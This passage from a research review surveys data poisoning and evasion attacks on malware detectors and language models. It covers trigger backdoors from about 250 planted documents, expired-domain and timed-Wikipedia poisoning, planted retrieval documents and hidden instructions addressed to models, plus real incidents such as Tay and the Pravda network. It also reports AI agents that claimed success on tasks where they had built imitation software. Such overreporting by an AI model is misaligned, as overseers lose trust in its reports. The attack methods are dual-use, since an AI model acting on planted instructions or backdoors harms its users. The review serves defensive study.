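| Windows, compresses to 128 numbers | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.15 | 0.63 → 0.59 |
| Android, compresses to 8 numbers | 1.03 → 0.87 | 1.97 → 2.18 | 1.88 → 1.98 |
| Android, compresses to 128 numbers | 0.79 → 0.89 | 1.72 → 2.35 | 1.72 → 2.39 |

Distances are comparable only within a row. With more poison, they rose in seven of the twelve cases, most sharply when a small autoencoder represented Windows files. With the larger autoencoder on Windows, all three distances fell, meaning the extra poison moved the attacker's files closer to the harmless centre. A team therefore cannot assume that an attacker who adds too much poison will undermine their own attack.

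The experiment also assumes that every file inserted at the update came from the attacker. Yang, Lie and Papernot chose this setup to isolate the effect of poison, but a real update would also include unpoisoned files, some of new kinds. In the largest Android test, the attacker's 4,000 files nearly equalled the whole later month's supply. If fewer of the attacker's files were mixed with unpoisoned ones, the crowding that pushed them outwards might not occur. Unpoisoned files could also weaken the backdoor, so the results do not show whether a realistic mixture would favour the attacker or the defender.

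### Hardening detectors that keep adapting

Screening decides which files a detector learns from, but attackers can also disguise malware to get past the updated detector. Li, Akil and Bertino tested such attacks in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026). They used AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that turns each file into an image. Each month it trains on labelled files from its original collection plus 500 randomly chosen ones from the latest month. It learns to represent old and new files similarly, so that what it learned from the old ones still applies. Li and colleagues attacked five successive versions, using malware from August to December 2024.

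One attacker had full access to the model and made small changes directly to the image, so the altered image need not correspond to a working program. The other had access only to the detector's score and used MalGuise, a tool that rewrites parts of a real program without changing what the program does. To harden AdvDA, Li and colleagues trained it further on files disguised by one of these attacks. "Old files too" in the table means they disguised the older training files as well as the new ones.

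| Training on disguised files | Weak image attack succeeds | Strong image attack succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Undisguised malware caught | Training time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Weak image attack, old files too | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Strong image attack, old files too | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
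| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| MalGuise, old files too | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Protection against one type of attack did not carry over to the other. Training on MalGuise files left AdvDA completely vulnerable to image attacks, and training on image attacks had little consistent effect on its resistance to MalGuise. Even within one type, training against the weak attack gave limited protection against the strong one.

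Protection against the strong image attack lowered the detection rate for ordinary malware by nearly 13 percentage points. Training on MalGuise versions of the new files barely reduced detection and took about half an hour more each month. Disguising the old files as well lowered MalGuise's success by only another two points, but made the detector miss more than two thirds of undisguised malware. For a team worried mainly about attackers who modify real programs, training on MalGuise versions of only the new files is clearly better.

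To compare the versions fairly, Li and colleagues tested attacks only on malware that all nine versions in their study already detected, between 54 and 541 files at a time. These were probably easy cases, so malware that AdvDA only just recognises may evade detection more often. The attackers could not influence training, so the results apply to evasion, not poisoning.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, allowed disguised malware into the updates but labelled it correctly. They trained Android detectors on apps from 2021 and updated each detector monthly with the 400 apps, out of roughly 4,700 new ones, whose classifications were least certain. The attacker knew the model fully and added fragments of harmless apps to every malicious app. In one test, the attacker stopped once the detector classified the app as harmless. In the other, the attacker continued until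 the classification also seemed certain enough to keep the app out of the analysts' queue. The table gives F1 scores over 30 months and, in brackets, the share of otherwise detected malware that escaped detection.

| Detector | No attack | Attacker aims to pass as harmless | Attacker also avoids the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.31 | 0.00 (100%) | 0.00 (100%) |
| LightGBM, boosted decision trees | 0.38 | 0.09 (81%) | 0.05 (83%) |
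| DRMD, trained to classify and to reject | 0.44 | 0.32 (26%) | 0.34 (21%) |
| MalSets | 0.38 | 0.38 (0%) | 0.38 (0%) |

The labels may partly explain why scores were low even without an attack. Herzog and colleagues counted an app as malware if two engines flagged it, so they included borderline apps that other tests left out.

All the malware DRMD had detected escaped when the disguised malware never entered retraining. About a quarter escaped when it did, so discarding those apps would have removed DRMD's best defence. DRMD did not get worse when the attacker tried to avoid the queue, perhaps because the attacker had to estimate the cut-off from the previous six months. Drebin, however, gained nothing when the disguised malware entered its retraining.

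Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets, a detector in which adding content to an app can never lower its malware score, so attackers cannot disguise malware by adding harmless content. The drawback is that harmless features no longer count in an app's favour. A version without this restriction scored 0.48 when nobody attacked it. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not prevent poisoning, since an attacker could put features typical of malware into harmless apps and submit them for training.

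### Correct labels, informed attackers and analysts' mistakes

Correctly labelled poison remains the hardest case for all of these screens. The drift detectors sometimes hindered it, partly because of a side effect of reconstruction that other designs may lack. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) describes a detector related to CADE that replaces the reconstruction step with a second classifier. Training such a detector does not require keeping poisoned files distinguishable, so adding more of them might not push them away from the harmless centre.

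Attackers who know the filter could also do better than those in the experiments. Yang, Lie and Papernot designed each disguise using either a substitute classifier or a substitute autoencoder, never both. An attacker who optimised against both could look for a disguise just strong enough to pass the classifier, which would avoid the overshooting that CADE detected. Herzog and colleagues tested an attacker who targeted both the verdict and the analysts' queue, but that attacker disguised malware and did not submit harmless files as poison.

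Both studies also assumed that analysts label every file correctly. If analysts check 500 files a month and mislabel 2% of them, ten wrong labels enter the training set each month, twice the number of poisoned examples that made several detectors flag TikTok. Random mistakes would be spread over many kinds of file, but an attacker can repeatedly submit the same deceptive kind. If two analysts checked every file, they could cover only 250 a month. If their mistakes were independent, both would mislabel the same file only about once in ten months. But a file designed to fool one analyst would probably fool the other for the same reason.

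## Experiments on language models: training cut-offs, poisoned text and retrieval

Analysts can check a useful share of the files that a malware classifier learns from. This is much harder for a language model, which learns from more web text than any team could read. But its owners can use retrieval, which lets the model read a new document when it answers a question.

### What a model misses after its training cut-off

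According to *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), more than 48,000 vulnerabilities were reported in 2025, or about 130 a day. The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each vulnerability it lists a number. A model asked about a flaw disclosed after its training cut-off can only guess unless it is given a document about it.

Repairing a vulnerability depends less on such facts, because the model can examine the faulty program. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex, on 190 repair tasks built from vulnerabilities published between May and December 2025. Each model received a working copy of the software and a description written like a user's bug report, and had to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. Nearly all the models did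 worse on vulnerabilities published after their own release than on earlier ones.

Luo and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to unfamiliar code. Qwen3-Coder took an average of 6.4 steps to make its first successful edit on the earlier vulnerabilities and 10.3 on the later ones. But a model's release date is a poor substitute for its training cut-off, which usually falls months earlier. For any model whose training data ended before May 2025, every vulnerability in the test came after the cut-off, so the cut-off cannot explain the difference between the two groups. The vulnerabilities may have changed. About a tenth of the tasks involve AI tools, which Luo and colleagues did not find in older tests.

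Test data is also hard to date. *A Systematic Approach to Predict the Impact of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Using LLMs* (2025) used a dataset released in March 2025 to test two models whose training data ended in late 2023, but some of the answers might have been online before the dataset came out.

Procedure made a surprisingly large difference to repairs. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 42% of the tasks with one set of tools and instructions and 28% with another. Luo and colleagues traced the gap to whether the instructions required the model to run tests before finishing. They also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, by training it further on about 4,000 recorded repairs by Claude Opus 4.5, and its success rate rose from 5% to 36%. The gains came from a better method of working rather than from facts about particular vulnerabilities. The model had learned to explore the code and test its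 changes, and it improved even in programming languages that were missing from an earlier version of the training set.

*CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, on threat intelligence, the reports and catalogues that analysts use to track attackers and their methods. The models answered questions first from memory, then with texts found by an ordinary search, and then with texts found by a search designed for each type of question.

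| Task | From memory | Ordinary search | Tailored search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link an entry in one catalogue to the matching entry in another | 4.5% | 65% | 97% |
| Name the attack techniques or weaknesses that a report describes | 49% | 54% | 59% |
| Combine several reports on the same attacker, malware or campaign | not tested | 48% | 55% |

The figures are averages over the ten models. The first two rows show how well the models' answers matched the correct catalogue entries, and the third shows the grades another language model gave the answers.

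The training cut-off explains little of the failure in the first row. The material dates from 2008 to 2025, and when Cheng and colleagues split the questions at the middle date for each task, scores on the older and newer halves typically differed by no more than two percentage points. The scoring was also strict, since a model that described the right weakness but gave the wrong catalogue number got no credit.

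Interpreting a report requires less looking up, and ordinary search sometimes made models worse at it. When naming attack techniques, GPT-5 scored 83% from memory, 74% with ordinary search and 90% with the tailored search. Each irrelevant entry the search returned could end up in the answer as a mistake. In *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025), simple retrieval of missing knowledge corrected up to 84% of a model's earlier errors, but the researchers had first identified what each model did not know.

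### Outdated advice in generated code

When a model writes a program, it often names the libraries the program needs (ready-made components written by others) and a version of each. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and checked the versions they named against a database of known vulnerabilities. In one test the models listed the libraries in a separate file, and in the other they wrote the version in a comment beside each library. The table shows the results for three of the models.

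| Model | Separate file: libraries given a version | Separate file: tasks with a known vulnerability | Comments: libraries given a version | Comments: tasks with a known vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 28% | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 34% | 88% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 31% | 91% | 51% |

About half of the tasks in the last column contained a vulnerable library, but the models' choices account for only part of that. Where a model named no version, Wang and colleagues assumed the newest release available in February 2026. The separate-file results therefore mostly describe the newest releases, and about 30% of those tasks still contained a known vulnerability. Naming specific versions seems to have added 17 to 20 percentage points. They also left out libraries with no recorded vulnerabilities, so ordinary programs would probably contain vulnerable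 libraries less often.

The versions that the models named were already old when their training data ended. GPT-5.4's typical choice had come out about 16 months before its cut-off, and the gap ranged from 9 to 31 months across all ten models. The ends of that range are uncertain because Wang and colleagues got the cut-offs for six of the models by asking the models themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose cut-off they did not get this way, had the lowest share of vulnerabilities that were already public at its cut-off, but even that was 72%.

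Training on more recent text alone would therefore not fix the problem. A version that has been out for years appears in far more tutorials and project files than last month's release, and Wang and colleagues think this is why the models tend to give older versions. For the popular library requests, which has had more than 50 releases, three quarters of the version numbers the models gave were the same release. The model with the latest stated cut-off, Qwen3.5, also had the longest gap.

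Asking the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference. Setting the versions from an outside source substantially reduced the number of vulnerabilities, while retrieved documents only slightly improved compatibility between the code and libraries. For this kind of question, a short, maintained list was more useful than newer training data or retrieved documents.

### Why 250 documents were enough

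The imbalance in the number of tutorials arises without any attacker. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how many hostile documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of training text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest model learned from 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write nonsense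 after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant visibly damaged text. With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 for models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and less than a twentieth of that share, 0.00016%, for the largest, but the result was almost the same.

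The SpamBayes filter described earlier helps to explain why, although a language model is far more complicated. If a word appeared only in the attacker's messages, it got the highest possible spam score, however much legitimate mail the filter had been trained on. Similarly, ordinary documents do not contain the trigger phrase, so they give the model no examples of normal text following it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset some dilution.

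A second set of experiments used a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The fine-tuning result matters to security teams because they are more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to build one.

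Checking a sample of the data would probably not reveal the attack. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so if other documents were about as long, the largest training set would hold about 155 million documents. A team that read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 15% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Automatic filters could do better, since long strings of random tokens are easy to recognise, but the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data without testing whether filters would catch them.

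Producing nonsense is also easy to measure, but it is an unlikely goal for a criminal. A more useful backdoor might make a model describe a malicious library as safe or overlook a certain flaw when it reviews code. Souly and colleagues do not know whether such behaviour needs more poisoned documents. If the attacker invents the library's name, a few documents might still be enough, because hardly any honest text will contradict them. Changing what a model writes about a well-known library would probably take many more.

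Later training may weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, the language switch gradually became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. After the first stage of training, developers also train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and the study did not test whether its backdoors would survive this. It cites earlier studies in which backdoors did survive, but one trained its larger models on less text than usual and another did not plant the backdoor during the first stage. Some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested have hundreds of billions of parameters, so the finding that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents applies to them only if it holds well beyond 13 billion parameters.

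### Curated lists whose contents change

Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves. An outsider would need a way to insert such documents, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two.

The first exploited how researchers shared large collections of images. Because of storage costs and copyright, many published only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloaded the images separately. Suppose a curator checks a photograph of a dog on a small website and adds its address to the list. Two years later the site's owner stops paying for the domain name, and an attacker buys it and puts a different image at the same address. Everyone who uses the unchanged list after that gets the attacker's image with the curator's caption.

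An attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of either of two collections, each with more than 400 million images. In a simulation with one of these collections, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, caused a model to misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two collections for signs that someone had already used the method, and found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

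The second way to insert poisoned text was through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove malicious edits within minutes, but developers train models on full copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The process copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made just before then would stay in the copy even if a volunteer reversed it soon after. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit. For other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%.

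They proposed defending against the first attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The downloading program then discards any image that does not match its hash. This stops the attack completely, but it also rejects harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. Hashes would cause a similar problem for security text, because the program would reject a vendor's correction to a vulnerability notice.

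They suggested defending against the Wikipedia attack by copying the articles in random order, or by holding each copy back while trusted editors removed bad edits. By their figures, volunteers reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The waiting-period formula given earlier assumed that people find poison at a steady rate, but at a steady rate volunteers who reversed half the edits in five minutes would reverse 90% in about 17 minutes. Volunteers evidently find obvious vandalism almost at once and the rest slowly, so waiting one day brings most of the benefit and waiting several weeks might add little. Edits written to influence a model while looking reasonable to a reader would mostly be among those found slowly.

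### Training on new text or giving it to the model to read

Both delays keep the newest text out of the model. Retrieval avoids the wait for a training run.

| | Continued training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of update | After the next training run and its tests | As soon as the search program has indexed the document |
| Removing a bad document | Go back to an earlier model and train again without it | Delete it from the collection |
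| Tracing an answer to its source | Difficult, because each document changes the parameters slightly | The system can record which documents the model read |
| Cost | Mostly in each update | Mostly in each question, which needs a search and a longer input |
| What it can add | Facts, skills and habits | Mainly facts |

*Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) makes the usual argument for retrieval in vulnerability work, that training is expensive and a finished model cannot learn the latest CVE entries. The main argument for training is the result in the last row of the table. Qwen3-32B became much better at repairs by practising them, and it is hard to see how a search program could have taught it to test its own changes.

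That training had its own vetting problem. Luo and colleagues used AI agents to turn catalogue entries into practice tasks. Each task took about 48 minutes, compared with the 5 to 24 hours that experts report. In a trial on 554 recent vulnerabilities, the agents reported success on 499, but human reviewers rejected 187 of those, most often because the agents had built an imitation of the software instead of installing it.

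*CVE-LLM* (2025) took the more cautious approach, training a model on past vulnerability assessments by a company's own experts. Experts also review the model's output. The developers plan to add blogs and websites to the training data because these carry continuous updates on vulnerabilities. This would make the model more current, but the developers could no longer rely on all its training data having been written or checked in-house.

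Retrieval also has problems unrelated to attackers. CVE entries change as people learn more, so a collection can hold an old and a corrected version of the same entry. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* trained a model on pairs of old and updated entries to prefer the update, so even its retrieval system needed some training.

Wording also causes problems. Different security companies call the same Russian state-sponsored group APT29, Cozy Bear or Nobelium, and an ordinary search for one name can miss reports that use another. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, when the model had to combine several sources, the reports it needed ranked ninth on average in the search results, while a typical system passes on only the first five texts. *CTIFoundry* (2026), which builds on those tests, adds that models confuse neighbouring catalogue entries with similar wording.

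### Planting false evidence in a collection

An attacker can avoid this problem by writing a document to match the expected question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that only a few such documents are needed. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds the documents to the collection without access to the other documents or the model.

The search program must select each text, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict, because a text that merely repeats the question would rank first but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two parts, one that resembles the question and one that supports the false answer.

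Researchers added five texts for each targeted question to a collection of 2.68 million. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions, even though the attacker knew nothing about the program that searched the collection. Five other attacks they tested for comparison succeeded less than 70% of the time. Rewording the question and filtering out unusual-looking text did not provide enough protection.

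The five texts made up about 0.0002% of the collection, but this share hardly matters. If the search program passes on five texts and the attacker wrote all five, all the text the model receives for that question comes from the attacker. Adding another million honest documents does not help unless some of them rank above the attacker's texts. However, each set of five texts targets only one question, so an attacker who wants to influence 100 different questions needs about 500 texts.

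These experiments used general-knowledge questions and older models such as GPT-4, so the success rates may not carry over to threat reports or current models. Cheng and colleagues provide an indirect comparison. In 100 selected cases, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89% when the search returned the right evidence. When it returned the wrong evidence, GPT-5 still scored 42% by using what it had learned in training, while a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, scored 18%. Nobody had written the wrong evidence to be convincing, so a deliberate attack could well do more damage. A model also has less relevant knowledge to draw on when a question concerns events after its training cut-off.

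Researchers have since varied the attack. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) lists versions that need only one document and others that aim to stop the system from answering. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes planted documents that take effect only for certain questions, much like a backdoor. The attacker does not change the model or the search program, so inspecting or retraining them would not reveal or remove the planted documents.

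*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) divides defences into four stages: filtering what the search returns, reordering the results, changing how the model uses them, and tracing a bad answer back to its source. *GuardRAG* (2026) works after the search and assumes that planted passages support one another. If they do, the natural defence of trusting a claim when several texts agree on it can fail, because an attacker who wrote three of the five texts would have the majority. Requiring agreement between independent publishers would be safer, but the system would have to know who is behind each text, and several websites can have one owner.

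Published success rates can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose an attack makes a system give the attacker's answer to 90 out of 100 questions, and a filter reduces this to 10. If the system now answers 50 questions correctly and gives a different wrong answer or no answer to the other 40, the filter has stopped most of the attacks, but only half of the users get a correct answer. *Prevented is Not Protected* points out that existing tests report attack success and usefulness as overall rates, which do not show what happened to the attacked questions.

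### Instructions hidden in documents

Some hostile documents contain instructions instead of false evidence. A language model receives the user's question and the retrieved text as one stretch of words, so it may follow instructions in the retrieved text instead of treating them only as information. An attacker can therefore write a web page with instructions for models to ignore a certain warning or recommend a certain product. If the model can also send messages or run programs, the instructions may cause it to take those actions as well as write something wrong.

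Zou and colleagues consider such instructions easier to detect than false evidence, because a command addressed to a model looks out of place in an ordinary document. Security text is an exception, because a report on this kind of attack may quote the hostile instruction, and a filter that removed every such command would also remove the report. False evidence is harder to detect because a false statement about which version fixes a flaw has the same form as a true one. Systems can limit the harm from instructions by restricting what a model may do after reading outside text, but this does not protect a person who believes a false answer.

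### Whether a vetted model with live retrieval resolves the tension

A team could train the model only on checked data and let it read current documents. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that models rely too readily on what they read, and that attackers can exploit this without touching the model's parameters. This approach keeps hostile new text out of the parameters, but someone or something still has to decide which text to believe when the model reads it. People may have weeks to examine a document before scheduled retraining gives it any effect, whereas a program using live retrieval may accept it seconds after publication.

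A model that searches the web is most exposed to false text when the subject is new. A few hours after a vulnerability is disclosed, the vendor's notice may be the only reliable text, and an attacker can easily publish five pages that match the likely questions better. A month later there will be many independent accounts, but the user will need a live search less. Campaigns that spread false text across the web can exploit the same early shortage of reliable sources.

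A team can limit retrieval to sources it has checked, such as official catalogues and vendors' notices. That removes most opportunities to plant a document, but it also excludes any early warning that appears first on an unknown researcher's blog. An approved website's domain can also change hands while its address stays on the list, a weakness that Carlini and colleagues found in lists of images. Holding documents back for a day would give others time to find the false ones, but the model would be missing a day's news. A team faces the same choices when it selects training data.

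Retrieval makes mistakes easier to undo. A team that deletes a planted document can also look up which answers drew on it and warn the people who received them. *Prevented is Not Protected* cites several tools that estimate which passages produced an answer. But this works only if someone notices the mistake and the system has kept records. Deletion also fails if the model's answers have been added to the collection as new documents, because the false claim then survives in texts the attacker did not write.

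The vetted model in this arrangement is also less certain to be safe than the term suggests. A team that starts from a general language model inherits training data that it did not choose and usually cannot inspect. It can check every example it adds through fine-tuning, but those checks would not detect 250 poisoned documents that someone else's web crawler may have collected years before.

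## Reported incidents in deployed systems

In the experiments above, researchers planted the hostile data themselves and could measure its effect. An operator who finds hostile data in a live system often doesn't know who sent it, why, or whether the model learned from it. Reported incidents are therefore good evidence that people try to influence what models learn, but weak evidence that they succeed.

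### Spam reported as legitimate mail

Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder is not spam. Bursztein (2018), who worked on protecting Google's services, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts to do this between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

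Unlike the attackers in the SpamBayes experiments, these attackers controlled the labels as well as the messages. Suppose a filter as simple as SpamBayes has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a spammer's web address appears in 100 of the spam messages and none of the legitimate ones. The address gets the worst possible score, 1. If false reports cause 50 of those messages to be relabeled as legitimate, the address appears in about 1% of each group. Its score falls to about 0.5, and the filter no longer treats it as evidence of spam.

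Bursztein treats the mass false reports as attempts to skew Gmail's filter, which is plausible because they have no obvious innocent purpose. He doesn't say whether any of them changed the filter. Gmail would have been harder to influence because it combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations.

He also describes people turning user feedback against others. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app, and a post on a criminal marketplace discussed using Google to harm a competitor. App ratings aren't necessarily used to train a model, so neither example proves poisoning, but both support the earlier point that attackers may want a system to penalise someone else's harmless content.

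### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

The American non-profit MITRE keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One of its cases involves the kind of shared malware collection that many detectors learn from. According to the copy of the entry in PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that many samples had reached a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time, and that their text strings were equivalent.

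The AI Vulnerability Database's copy, AVID (2023), adds that all the samples had the same compile time. Someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce variants of one original file. Some variants would not run, but antivirus engines still assigned them to the ransomware family.

An early version of the record, *added VirusTotal case-study*, credits the report to Christiaan Beek of McAfee. It makes stronger claims, stating that most of the files would not run and that they "poisoned the dataset" used to identify the family. AVID words the first claim more cautiously. The second is true only in the sense that misleading files entered a shared collection. None of these records names a company that trained on the files or a model whose verdicts changed.

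The uploader's purpose is also unknown. A criminal checking which variants escaped detection or a student trying out metame could have uploaded the same files. The evidence supports only a suspicion of poisoning, although NIST's taxonomy of attacks lists the case as an example of it.

McAfee noticed the uploads because they distorted the apparent spread of the ransomware. A team that used upload counts to choose which families its analysts inspected could have spent part of its labelling budget on broken files, even if its model never trained on them.

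### How much Tay learned from its users

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. According to *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016), the company had designed it to learn from conversations with real people. Users soon got it to post racist and other hateful messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. In a statement quoted in Gadget Hacks' *It Only Took Twitter 16 Hours to Make This Chatbot Racist*, Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users.

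Microsoft's chatbot Tay appears to have moved from curated data to a live feed, although its messages alone do not establish that it learned from its users. An article at Zeus News quotes Microsoft's description of Tay's original data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" and suggests that the filtering stopped once the chatbot was public.

Tay made many of its offensive posts after users told it to "repeat after me", according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. A program can copy a sentence without learning from it, so replies that nobody dictated are stronger evidence that Tay learned from users. When a user asked about the comedian Ricky Gervais, Tay produced a sentence linking Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism. An article in the AI Incident Database treats this as a sign that Tay had absorbed language from its attackers. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) instead describes the sentence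 as a typical mistake by a program that recombines phrases from a large body of text.

*Tay AI Chatbot* reports that Tay also replied "It was made up" when asked whether the Holocaust had happened. Holocaust denial was online long before Tay's release, so the reply could have come from its original data. It could also have come from recent messages kept in a temporary memory, without any change to Tay's parameters. Harvard D3's *Tay* describes it as likely that users' tweets entered the training data, but that is a supposition about how Microsoft ran the system. Settling the matter would require asking the same questions of the pre-release version and the version from the end of that day.

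### False web pages in answers and in training data

News reports about false web pages often confuse what a chatbot finds through search with what its model learned in training.

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* reproduces a technology journalist's account of a made-up article that ranked the journalist as the world's best hot dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim in less than 24 hours. That speed suggests they found the article through search rather than in their training data, despite Schneier's title, since developers do not normally train and release a new model within a day.

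The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin propaganda, is a much larger case. Sadeghi, who led research on the network at the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, cites an American Sunlight Project estimate of 182 domains and about 3.6 million articles a year. One of the sites attracted fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, which makes it plausible that the publishers were writing for machines. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, written by American Sunlight Project researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes this only as a "potential intent".

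In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots, tested with 15 false stories from the network, repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "retrieved data". NewsGuard also claimed, in a passage reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that millions of the network's articles were "now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, which a test of 15 stories cannot support.

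*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, reports a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited Pravda sites, and four of those used the site to support a falsehood.

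The type of question mattered more than the average suggests:

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five closely matching obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The study attributes the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and finds little evidence of deliberate manipulation. It also criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions, withholding its full list of questions and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

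The obscure questions help explain why the two rates differ, but a data void doesn't rule out manipulation. Someone who wants a search program to select false pages would do best to write about subjects nobody else covers. According to the study, successful manipulation would produce citations across many kinds of question, but a targeted campaign could produce the narrow pattern in its results. Thirteen questions asked on one day are also too few to estimate how often ordinary users encounter such answers.

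The best evidence on training data comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. It then tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base could continue known articles from their opening sentence. This model has not had the later training that makes a chatbot conversational, so it is more likely to reproduce memorised text.

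| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing from the site |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without article text, in the sample checked | Nothing from the pages |
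| A press release from Chinese state television about a documentary | The text of such releases on Glassbridge sites | The press release, almost word for word |
| The English-language Pravda site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Not testable, because the model's training cut-off was December 2023 |

The RT result shows that propaganda can enter a model's parameters, but it doesn't prove that the text came from Common Crawl, since other websites may have copied the article. It also doesn't show that a chatbot would present the article's claims as true when a user asked about them, because the test only involved completing the article from its first sentence. The failure to reproduce Doppelgänger's text is also inconclusive, because a model can learn from a page without memorising it.

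DFRLab predicts that the Pravda material will "almost certainly" skew future models, which goes further than these results support. Even 40,000 pages would be only about 0.002% of a typical crawl of two billion, and developers may filter them out. DFRLab cites the experiment in which 250 documents planted a backdoor, but no honest text competed with the trigger phrase in those documents. Only Pravda's obscure claims face so little competition, so they are the most likely to affect a model.

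In January 2026, opponents of AI openly announced Poison Fountain, a project to make AI models less accurate. *Poisoning AI Data* (Red Hot Cyber, 2026) explains that the project asks website owners to link to pages of false or harmful material, which the organisers hope developers' crawlers will collect. Some members work for major American AI companies, according to a source cited by Futurism. The intent is certain, but it is not evidence of how many pages survive developers' filters or whether any model has become worse.

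### A curated database that fell behind

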